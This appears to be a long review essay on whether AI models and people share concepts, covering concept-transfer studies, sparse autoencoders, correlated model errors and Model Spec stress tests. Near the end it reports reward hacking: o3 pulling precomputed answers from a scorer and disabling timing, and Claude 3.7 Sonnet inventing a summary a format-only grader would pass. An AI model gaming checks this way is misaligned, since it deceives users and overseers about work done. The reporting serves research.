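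This shows that some broad human-like structure can emerge from very little supervision, but not that a network with eight classes shares more terms with us than one with 1,000. The 1,854 kinds of object include gorillas, engines and asparagus, and similarity across such a wide range depends heavily on whether something is an animal, a vehicle or food, so a network can score well by keeping these groups apart.

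Mehta and Bonner also report that the eight-class network matched people better on 82% of the individual concepts and in all ten of the larger groups they examined. But these scores compare each concept with concepts from every group, so they do not separately measure fine distinctions, such as that between a gorilla and a chimpanzee. The researchers acknowledge that recognising finer categories takes further learning. The network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes is the obvious choice for a request that depends on one of those classes, even though the similarities it represents between concepts are less like people's overall.

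### How much people differ from one another

People do not fully agree on what words mean either. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each participant judged one animal or politician against all 36 pairs of the other nine in its group, and saw every pair twice.

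Participants repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so most of their judgements were stable. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between different people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% across concepts. These figures are hard to interpret because randomly chosen pairs from a large group will agree on a question with two answers at least about half the time, so 33% cannot be a simple rate of agreement.

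Their clustering analysis is more informative. It groups people whose answers could plausibly come from the same underlying concept, allows for inconsistency within each person's answers, and adds groups only when the data support them. With up to 100 people for each concept, it found 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. The researchers then applied a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants in the population.

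Participants also tended to overestimate how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. An engineer may likewise not realize that a colleague means something different by "non-porous" than she does.

The linguist William Labov showed that people also differ in which objects they apply a word to, something that questions about similarity do not test. When he changed the width, depth or contents of a container, or gave it a handle, people disagreed over whether to call it a cup, a mug or a bowl. They disagreed more about unusual containers than about typical ones.

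### How people give each other tasks anyway

A traditional explanation of successful communication is that people who grow up in the same community end up with similar concepts. A child who calls a sheep a dog finds that nobody understands, and learns to use the word differently. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, doubt that communication requires such similarity. They suggest that speakers mainly need to avoid conflict between their concepts, which is easier than making them agree.

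To explore this, they modeled each speaker as a set of word meanings computed from a different collection of text. The speakers coordinated by choosing which dimensions of meaning to use, so that their similarity ratings for a list of word pairs fit a target. This improved the fit for those pairs but did not reliably bring the two speakers' whole systems of concepts closer together. The simulated speakers never carried out a task, so the result is only suggestive.

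People also adjust their words to each other in conversation, so two people who start with different words can settle on one after a brief exchange. A program with a fixed list of commands could not do this. Kabbach and Herbelot describe the problem this caused in the 1990s for designers of computer interfaces, who needed verbs for a program's functions. People rarely chose the same verb for the same function, with agreement ranging from 0.07 to 0.18. When people instead saw a verb and had to say what it would do, agreement was 0.15.

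Conversation works partly because speakers share background knowledge, some of it local, and can guess what the other person knows. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, asked 325 people to match words with colours on a board of 480 shades. The mostly Spanish-speaking participants tended to choose yellow for "tractor" because of a popular Spanish song, although real tractors are often red or green. The study also tested 162 models that link images with text on the same task. The models followed people's choices for concrete things such as food and plants but diverged on abstract words, subjective words and popular culture, where they often defaulted to blue. Models trained on carefully selected data avoided the worst mismatches better than models trained on larger unfiltered collections.

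Speakers also rely on experts to decide what some words cover, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. Someone can order a gold ring without being able to tell gold from pyrite, as long as a jeweller can.

A coating-design system with no model of people would lack most of the background that colleagues share. Unlike a human colleague, it could not anticipate that the engineer would object to fine channels in the hardest film.

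The machine could still respond to simple corrections. If the engineer rejects a film, the machine can treat it as a case that "non-porous" does not cover, without needing a theory of her mind. But she has to discover each misunderstanding herself, and people tend to assume that others use words the way they do.

Reliance on experts carries over best to machines. The engineer can define "non-porous" as passing a standard leak test, as she might for a colleague, if the machine can predict the test's result.

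Her colleague also has an advantage because he would probably suggest coatings like those already in use, and people's concepts rarely conflict on familiar cases. The designer searches among structures that nobody has made, and even two engineers might disagree about what counts as a leak in one of them.

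## Terms that work only within one family of models

A term can be reliable in one family of models and unreliable in another. Suppose a developer sells three coating-design models built on the same base model, and all three classify a film as non-porous if it contains less than 1% empty space. An engineer who learns how one of them applies the word can predict how the other two will. A rival developer's models may instead classify a film as non-porous if no continuous path runs through it. Each family is consistent, but if the engineer switches supplier, the same request will cover different films.

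The engineer may use "non-porous" differently from both families of models, so agreement among models cannot show that any of them applies a term as she does. For example, some language models treat the word "lack" as an instruction to be brief, which few people would guess.

Agreement within a family becomes useful once she has checked one member of it. Let d(A, B) be the share of cases to which exactly one of two parties applies a term. For the engineer H and two machines M₁ and M₂,

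|d(H, M₁) − d(M₁, M₂)| ≤ d(H, M₂) ≤ d(H, M₁) + d(M₁, M₂)

The upper limit holds because whenever she and M₂ label a film differently, M₁'s label must differ from one of theirs. If she differs from M₁ on 2% of films, and M₂ differs from M₁ on 1%, then she differs from M₂ on between 1% and 3%. If M₂ comes from another family and differs from M₁ on 15% of films, she differs from M₂ on between 13% and 17%. By checking M₁, she can therefore conclude that a close relative is nearly as good, but she cannot conclude the same about a model that applies the term differently.

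### Passing a concept from one model to another

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models convey concepts to each other. One model, the transmitter, receives a concept such as "this joke ends with a surprise" and marks each text yes or no. Another model, the receiver, sees the marked texts but not the concept, and writes a rule to explain the marks. The transmitter then marks new texts twice, once using the original concept (m) and once using the receiver's rule (m′). The score is the mutual information I(m; m′), which is the number of bits of information that one set of marks provides about the other.

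The scores were mostly low. With a definition as the message, the two sets of marks matched with an average balanced accuracy of 61% for Llama-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B across 236 concepts. Guessing gives 50%. If yes and no are equally common, 61% accuracy corresponds to about 0.035 bits of information out of a possible 1. Receivers were much better at recovering mechanical rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

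A high score would not prove that the models have the right concept either. If the transmitter marks long jokes instead of surprising ones, and the receiver infers that rule, both score well. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The test measures whether two models can share some rule, and people take no part in it.

### Three groups of concepts

For its main result, the study sorts 1,270 concepts from eight kinds of writing, including humour, patents and peer review, by whether stronger models agree on them more. To measure agreement, the researchers have 14 models from five developers' families (Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Mistral and Phi) each apply the same definition to the same 300 texts. They correlate each model's answers with the average answers of the others, giving every family equal weight, and correct for the model's own inconsistency. An appendix explains that the sorting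 uses this measure rather than the reconstruction score. It may be the more useful measure for a task vocabulary, since it compares how models apply a term.

They then plot agreement against a model's general capability. They measure capability with 240 questions that a program can check. For each concept, they fit a straight line and an S-shaped curve that levels off, and keep whichever fits better after a penalty for complexity. The benchmark is how well the three strongest models agree with the others on simple rules, such as whether a text contains a digit.

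| Group | Concepts | What the curve does | Agreement among the strongest models | Kind of concept that is unusually common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches | 321 | Levels off, and not clearly below the benchmark | 0.75 | Local patterns, such as a joke's setup and punchline |
| Rising | 884 | Still climbs at the strongest model | 0.68 | Whole-text structure, such as a coherent fictional world |
| Bounded | 65 | Levels off clearly below the benchmark | 0.52 | Identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes |

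The labels are somewhat generous. A concept "reaches" the benchmark if the data are consistent with a ceiling that high. A rising concept has no identifiable ceiling yet, so nobody knows whether stronger models will fully agree on it.

The benchmark also differs between kinds of writing, from 0.36 for patents to 0.79 for humour. All 65 bounded concepts come from the four kinds with the highest benchmarks: 41 from humour, 13 from news homepages, 9 from peer review and 2 from creative writing. A concept whose agreement stopped at 0.6 would count as bounded in humour but not in patents, so the lack of bounded concepts in patents does not show that models agree more about patents than about humour.

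Only about 15 of the 65 concepts (23%) concern identity and social groups, though this is a larger share than in the other groups of concepts. About a third of the 65 depend on something outside the text, compared with 12% of the rest. Both figures fit the researchers' explanation that these concepts rely on knowledge people acquire by belonging to a community.

Spangher and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the bounded concepts but did not find one. Giving the receiver 90 marked texts instead of 30 did not help it reconstruct the concepts. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models, also stayed below the benchmark on all 65 concepts. Individual models marked these concepts as consistently as any other concepts, but the largest models agreed with each other least on them. A model can evidently apply a term consistently in a way that other strong models do not share.

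The membership of the group is less certain. When the researchers varied the data within measurement error, a bounded concept kept its label in 65% of trials on average. When they used other measures of capability, the number of bounded concepts fell to 12 in one case and rose to 273 in another. Among those 12, the lean towards identity and social groups was no longer statistically significant. The lean also lost significance when they removed the strongest model from each curve, although the number of bounded concepts barely changed.

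People agree on many of the concepts that divide the models. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of these 65 concepts, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of them. For example, trained annotators agree well on whom a dark-humour meme targets. Models agree, or are moving towards agreement, on the other 679 concepts with such studies, but people agreed poorly on 53% of them, including how funny a joke is. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies used different texts and sometimes different definitions, but it suggests that agreement among models is a poor guide to agreement among people.

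### Names and definitions

The researchers fitted all 14 models together, so their three groups don't separate terms that work within one family from terms that work nowhere. Elsewhere in the study, a concept's name alone was sometimes enough for models of one family, while models of another needed its definition. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether a name is enough depends on the model that receives it. How often the name appears in a large collection of training text did not predict when models would learn the concept.

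Adding a definition to a name can make it behave almost like a different term. In a separate check, a stronger model judged whether concepts applied to particular texts, once from the name alone and once from the name with its definition. The definition changed 46% of its verdicts.

Definitions seem to transfer between families more easily. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote explanations of 52 concepts, and nine Llama and Qwen models then applied them. The researchers compared the results with the consensus of other models on the 35 concepts that had enough texts of both kinds. Models did almost equally well with explanations from either family. They scored 0.003 higher with explanations from their own, a difference that could easily be chance. An engineer who moves from a Llama model to a Qwen model may therefore be able to keep using "non-porous" if she has been giving the model a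 written definition and not just the word.

Adding marked examples to definitions did not make them more portable between models. For 449 concepts, the researchers added two texts marked yes and two marked no to the definition. This helped noticeably with 42 concepts for Qwen2.5-14B and 43 for Llama-70B, but only four concepts were on both lists, about as many as expected by chance (42 × 43 / 449 ≈ 4). So if examples clarified a term for one model, that gave no reason to expect them to clarify it for the other.

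These results modestly support a vocabulary that avoids human categories. Kumar and Garrabrant proposed that people translate tasks into terms that do not refer to humans. Terms about identity and audience seem to be among the hardest for models to share, while local patterns were the easiest, a result that held in nearly every check. By analogy, the engineer should expect less trouble with "contains a channel wider than a water molecule" than with "looks reputable to customers".

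The analogy is weak, though. Most of the 65 bounded concepts were unrelated to identity or social groups, so removing human categories would not remove the problem. Spangher and colleagues studied only creative and qualitative writing, and they do not know whether factual or procedural concepts behave the same way. All their models learned from human text, but the coating designer did not.

### Signals that pass only between close relatives

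Some information passes between models that share a base model but is meaningless to other models and to people. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call one form of this transfer "subliminal learning". They told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that did not fit the required format, then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

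The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models, even if they came from the same developer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, which fits reports that the two started from the same initial weights. "Family" in this experiment therefore means models that share initial weights, which is a narrower group than all of one developer's models.

A short argument explains why the starting point matters. Let two copies of a network start from the same weights, and let training move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, the teacher's output changes by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step towards matching the teacher's output, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

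Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the result no longer holds.

This finding is about training, and nobody would use such number sequences to state a task, but it matters to anyone who trains a replacement machine on the old machine's output. A replacement that shares the old machine's base may inherit quirks that no inspection of the training data would reveal, while one with a different base may not inherit a way of applying terms that the engineer relied on.

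### Two dictionaries for one network

Researchers can check whether two families share a term by looking for the matching feature inside each model. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries respond to something a person can describe, such as percentages or adverbs of frequency. If these entries were the model's own basic concepts, researchers could compare models by comparing their dictionaries.

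In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether even a single model consistently yields the same dictionary. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random initial weights. They then matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each entry has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the model's state. They counted an entry as shared if matching on either direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both directions.

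By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest entry in the second dictionary responded to fragments of words.

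The underlying model was the same in every comparison, so these differences come from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up a model's internal states, and that none is a complete list of the features the model uses. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Some older designs gave more stable results, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries found that over 90% of entries were shared.

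A missing match between two families is weak evidence that one of them lacks a concept. Even on the same model, one autoencoder run might produce separate entries for wide and fine channels, while another sorts channels by shape. An engineer who cares about channel width could instead train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a particular property from a model's internal state. A probe for width might work on models from both families even if neither model's autoencoder has an entry for it.

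### Tools that cross families

Researchers have recently built shared tools directly instead of matching separate ones afterwards. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models from different developers: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, each with roughly a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but every dictionary entry must serve all four. About half the time during training, the four models jointly determine which entries are used. Otherwise, one model picked at random determines them for all four. Each model's version of the selected entries must also help reconstruct the internal states of the other three.

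Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, link models through a common space instead of a common dictionary. For each model m, an encoder E_m maps an internal state h_m(x) into this space and a decoder D_m maps it back. Training aims for

D_m(E_m(h_m(x))) ≈ h_m(x) and E_m(h_m(x)) ≈ E_n(h_n(x))

so that each model keeps its own information and any two models place the same text x at nearly the same point. The researchers trained the space on four models and then froze it. A fifth, OLMo-2-7B, joined afterwards by learning only its own encoder and decoder from unlabelled text. About 10,000 matched positions in the text were enough.

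Both methods preserve most of what tools made for a single model can do.

| Tool | Measure | Tool made for the model | Shared or borrowed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for four models (Ognev and colleagues) | Variance explained | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| Probes for nine properties of text, on the four original models (Kim and colleagues) | Area under the curve (chance is 0.5) | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| The same probes on OLMo (Kim and colleagues) | Area under the curve | Not reported | 0.959 |
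| Interpreter made for Qwen2.5-7B, on the four original models (Kim and colleagues) | Correct property, out of nine | 95.3% on Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2–94.4% |
| The same interpreter on OLMo (Kim and colleagues) | Correct property, out of nine | 95.3% on Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% |

The interpreter in the last two rows describes a model's internal state in words, and a classifier then predicts from the description which of nine kinds of text the model was processing.

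Descriptions of dictionary entries also worked across models. Ognev and colleagues wrote a description for each entry, kept those that clearly identified their entry in at least one model, and found that these usually identified the same entry in the others. Only about 17% of the descriptions for the shared dictionary were clear enough to keep, but clear descriptions were also scarce for separate dictionaries. They later attached the shared dictionary to models that had played no part in building it, including one from another laboratory, and it reconstructed those models' states about as well as dictionaries made for them.

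Models were less consistent in how they used an entry. The researchers scored how closely each entry was tied to a model's inputs and to its outputs, and these scores correlated across models at only 0.52 and 0.48, respectively. The researchers conclude that two models can connect an entry with similar contexts but use it differently when they predict text. An engineer could therefore find "channel" in two machines even though only one of them takes channels into account when it chooses a film.

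The shared dictionary also can't establish whether the models had converged before anyone connected them, because its training rewards entries that work for all four. It does show that people can build a common vocabulary for these models, which may be all a specifier needs.

Before building their common space, Kim and colleagues tested nine candidate models against Llama-3.2-3B. They fitted a linear map from each candidate's states to Llama's and checked how often a mapped state was closest to the matching text out of 4,096. Four candidates succeeded at least 98% of the time. The other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, succeeded less than 5% of the time. The researchers left those five out, so their results describe models already known to be compatible.

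A model family can fail this test and still be compatible under other conditions. Ognev and colleagues included a smaller Gemma-3 model in their dictionary without difficulty. They read the models' states at a later layer and trained a more flexible connection, and either difference could explain the better result.

Success was also greatest on broad distinctions. In Kim and colleagues' probe tests, scores for toxicity were almost perfect, but the toxic texts were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles, so a probe could score well by recognising the source. The anger and joy texts came from a single collection, and scores for telling them apart were lower, between 0.81 and 0.89 on the four original models. Probes made for each model separately did no better, so the common space probably did not cause the lower scores.

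Two failures affected OLMo in particular. The shared probe for social bias scored 0.85 on it, compared with at least 0.95 on each of the original models. The second failure was in sentiment, and the borrowed interpreter's overall accuracy of 84.9% obscured it. The interpreter did well on most kinds of text, but it led the classifier to recognise OLMo's sentiment texts only 6% of the time, compared with 100% for Qwen2.5-7B. A shared probe could still read sentiment from OLMo's states with a score of 0.97, so the information had reached the common space and was lost later.

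### Replacing the machine

If the engineer's new coating designer shares a base model with the old one, she can reasonably start from her existing terms. If it comes from another family, she may still be able to reuse a probe for channels by running the same films through both machines and fitting an adapter between them. Fitting the adapter requires no labels, so this method suits a machine that has learned nothing about people. But the adapter would connect the two machines only to each other, not to her. If the old probe failed to distinguish empty space from leakage, it will also fail to do so on the new machine.

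A second machine from the same family is also a poor check on the first. If each accepts a leaky film with probability e, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

e² + ρe(1 − e)

If each machine is wrong on 10% of cases (e = 10%), both are wrong on the same case 1% of the time when their mistakes are independent, 5.5% when the correlation ρ between their mistakes is 0.5, and 10% when they always make the same mistakes. Using a second machine from another family should lower ρ, though not necessarily to zero. On difficult word senses, the leading models from different developers agreed with each other more than with professional lexicographers.

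After any replacement, she should recheck each term, because an average can hide a complete failure like the one with OLMo and sentiment. Terms she has used as bare names need the most attention, and she may have to define them. She should also test what the machine does with each term, since it can detect channels without avoiding them.

If she compares her judgement with the machine's on 300 randomly chosen films and finds no disagreement, she can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of films of that kind. She should therefore draw the 300 from the new machine's highest-ranked candidates, which may be quite unlike those the old one preferred.

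## Where specification errors occur

When a machine returns a film that leaks, the engineer has to find out what was wrong with her request before she can correct it. One possible explanation is that the fault lies in the residual features, which the machine has and she does not. On this view, her words cover the same things for her and the machine wherever they share the relevant features, and errors occur exactly where they do not. A list of the machine's residual features would then also be a list of the errors to expect.

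This view claims that residual features cause errors and that nothing else does. Even the first claim needs qualifying, because many residual features are harmless. A materials model probably encodes a great deal about crystals that engineers have no words for, and much of it helps the model predict hardness correctly. A residual feature causes an error only when it leads the machine to an outcome that the specifier would reject.

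### Different readings and contradictory rules

OpenAI's Model Spec states in ordinary language how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests that the spec fails to settle. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation, and had language models write user requests in which the values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph that promises, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

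The researchers put over 300,000 such scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model rated, from 0 to 6, how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values. The standard deviation of these ratings measures how much the models disagree. Three judge models then read the Model Spec and labelled answers from five OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if most judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

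All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of faults in the document. Five very different answers cover a wide range of options, so if the rules were clear and consistent, at least one should usually pass.

The exact figures depend heavily on the judges, who agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% and o3 to 35.5%. If a single judge's objection fails an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Since "ambiguous" counts as a failure, the figures partly measure how unsure the judges were.

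Some of the judges' disagreements are about what a single word covers. A user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories was not factually accurate. In another case, a model explained a simplified method for assessing loans. Claude 4 Sonnet treated this as an educational example, while o3 treated it as financial advice that lacked the required disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and report that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights.

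Other failures occur because the rules conflict. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. When a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, a model breaks one of these rules whether it answers or refuses.

Let E_r(p) be the set of answers that satisfy rule p under reading r. The rules contradict each other on a request if, under every reasonable reading, no answer belongs to all of the sets E_r(p). If some reasonable readings allow an answer but two parties use different readings, the problem is an unshared term, and they can solve it by agreeing on a definition.

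The same request can fall on either side of this line, depending on how its words are read. Suppose the engineer wants a non-porous film that also lets hydrogen escape from the steel. No film will do if "non-porous" means that nothing gets through, but several might if it means that liquid water does not. Zhang and colleagues' example about intentions is similar. They trace the conflict partly to the Model Spec not listing the risks in question, so a fuller list might remove the conflict.

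The 9.7% covers both kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how many come from unshared terms. But the judges' arguments show that different readings cause some of them. Zhang and colleagues add that people would also find these readings subjective, so a model may have no settled standard to learn for what counts as "factual", for example.

### Features that only one model has

Researchers can also look for unshared features inside the models. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for two models, but its training favours entries useful for both, so it tends to miss features that only one of them has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, corrected for this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Entries reserved for one model are not used to reconstruct the other's internal states.

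They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. To find out what an entry does, they amplified or suppressed it and observed how the model's answers changed. These were the clearest results:

- Qwen had an entry for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. By default, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. With the entry amplified it produced something like propaganda, and with the entry suppressed it gave a more truthful answer. The DeepSeek model had a similar entry.
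- Llama had an entry for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.
- GPT-OSS had an entry for its identity as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. With the copyright entry amplified, it refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

As a check, the researchers fitted a linear map between each pair of models and used it to transfer each entry from one model to the other. None had a similar effect in the other model. Features of this kind could plausibly cause specification errors. Someone who asked Qwen and Llama for "a neutral account" of Chinese politics might well get two different accounts.

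The examples are not a representative sample, though, because Jiralerspong and Bricken chose them by looking for entries with worrying descriptions. They report that most of the exclusive entries made no meaningful difference to behaviour. The American exceptionalism entry appeared in only four of five training runs. They also point out that an exclusive entry is evidence about how a model represents a concept, not about whether it has that concept. Llama may understand what agreement with the Communist Party is but encode it in a way that no linear map can match to Qwen's encoding.

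Every entry in the list also has an ordinary English description, because an entry that nobody could describe would never have looked worrying enough to be selected. These features distinguish one model from another, but they do not distinguish the model from people, who know what copyright and propaganda are. Comparing two models is therefore a poor way to find the features that a specifier lacks, since it misses any that both models have and flags some that she shares.

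### Features that machines share and people lack

Image classifiers provided an early example of features that machines share but people do not notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that a classifier put them in the wrong class, then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class. Nearly every new label looked wrong to a person, yet networks trained on the relabelled photographs classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that correlate with the classes, which Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features. Different networks learn many of the same non-robust features, which helps to explain why an image that fools one network often fools another.

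Later research suggests that these features depend on how a network learns. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), they are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. Fort and colleagues' multi-resolution training also changed which alterations fooled a network. So the networks in the original experiments agreed partly because they had all learned the same way. As in the earlier example of the apple and the toaster, non-robust features do little harm until something searches for an image that scores highly.

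Language models also apply some category terms the same way as each other but differently from a human reference. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 questions about whether a particular writing system has a particular feature. On 172 (5.7%), all four models gave the same answer and the reference data gave the opposite one. Either the models use a different definition of the category than the reference does, or they all have the same wrong information about the script. The count doesn't show which, but a user who wanted a list of scripts with that feature would get the wrong list in both cases.

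### When most models make the same mistake

Most research on shared mistakes uses exam questions with known answers, so the mistakes it measures are not specification errors. It still shows how often models that seem independent get the same question wrong, and therefore how far a specifier can rely on one model to check another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from several hundred language models. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger collection, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because one wrong option often attracts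 more answers than the others, from people as well as models.

More accurate models had more similar errors. In the four-option collection, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that if both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on errors about 13 percentage points more often. A shared company adds only 2 points. In the larger collection, accuracy adds about 5 points, less than a shared company (7) or a shared architecture (8).

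Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure asks how far they agree beyond that:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the agreement they observed, calculated from the probabilities that each model gives to the options. The expected agreement c_exp is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are always certain and are right on 80% of four-option questions,

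c_exp = 0.8² + 0.2² / 3 ≈ 0.65

If they actually give the same answer 85% of the time, κ is about 0.57. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that κ rose with capability. The models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

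Newer studies generally find strong correlations too, but they disagree about whether models from different families are safer to combine:

- In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), errors correlated at 0.68 when the same model answered repeatedly, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. Combining models from different families often helped, though hardly at all on two benchmarks where the models were about equally strong.
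- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models on numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 once the researchers limited the effect of extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike.

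Correlations between models' errors are hard to interpret, as forecasting shows. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events correlated at 0.77 on average. The study compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. But some of the models' correlation comes from the events themselves, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unexpected happens.

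Shared errors limit the accuracy of majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got an item wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of items, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of items, but the vote had no way to identify which one.

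Some errors would remain even if every model had to agree on an answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a group of leading ones were wrong together on about 3% of questions, far more often than their average pairwise correlation predicted. This estimate rests on only 16 such questions in one set and 6 in another. The same pattern can arise if, for example, 3% of films mislead every machine and each machine also makes independent mistakes on the rest, so that it is wrong on 10% of films overall. Any two machines then have an error correlation of about 0.28, which looks modest, but they will all agree on the wrong answer for 3% of films however many machines the engineer adds.

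The same thing happens when one model grades another against its own answers. The grade differs from the true accuracy by

P(both wrong, with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of questions and the model on 40%. Both are wrong on 18%, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The model's true accuracy is 60%, but the judge will score it at about 69%. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models. In Goel and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

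Searching for disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues did, will tend to miss errors of this kind. In one of their examples, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The refusals broke the Model Spec's rule that models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, but a search for disagreement alone would have missed them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusals to another of the Model Spec's principles, about factual accuracy. Judges could also miss such cases if they share the models' reading.

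These results suggest that errors also occur where models are alike. Errors may still occur only where models differ from the specifier, because she may lack a feature that all the models share.

### Knowing what the user wanted

Some errors occur even though the machine seems to have the relevant concept. The best-known cases involve reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes several. In one, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote a program that searched the scoring system for the correct answer, already calculated there, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

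METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In one set of trials, METR added instructions to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat, but these made almost no difference. o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most of the 20 runs for each instruction. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists, with real consequences.

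This behaviour was rare in most settings. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could read the whole scoring function. The people who attempted METR's tasks also had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

METR contrasts o3 with an older system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and scored points in a way its designers had not intended. The older system had no information about what people wanted from the game, so it lacked its designers' concept of playing well. The coating designer is closer to this older system than to o3.

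Training seems to matter even when the underlying model stays the same. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary for the empty file. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

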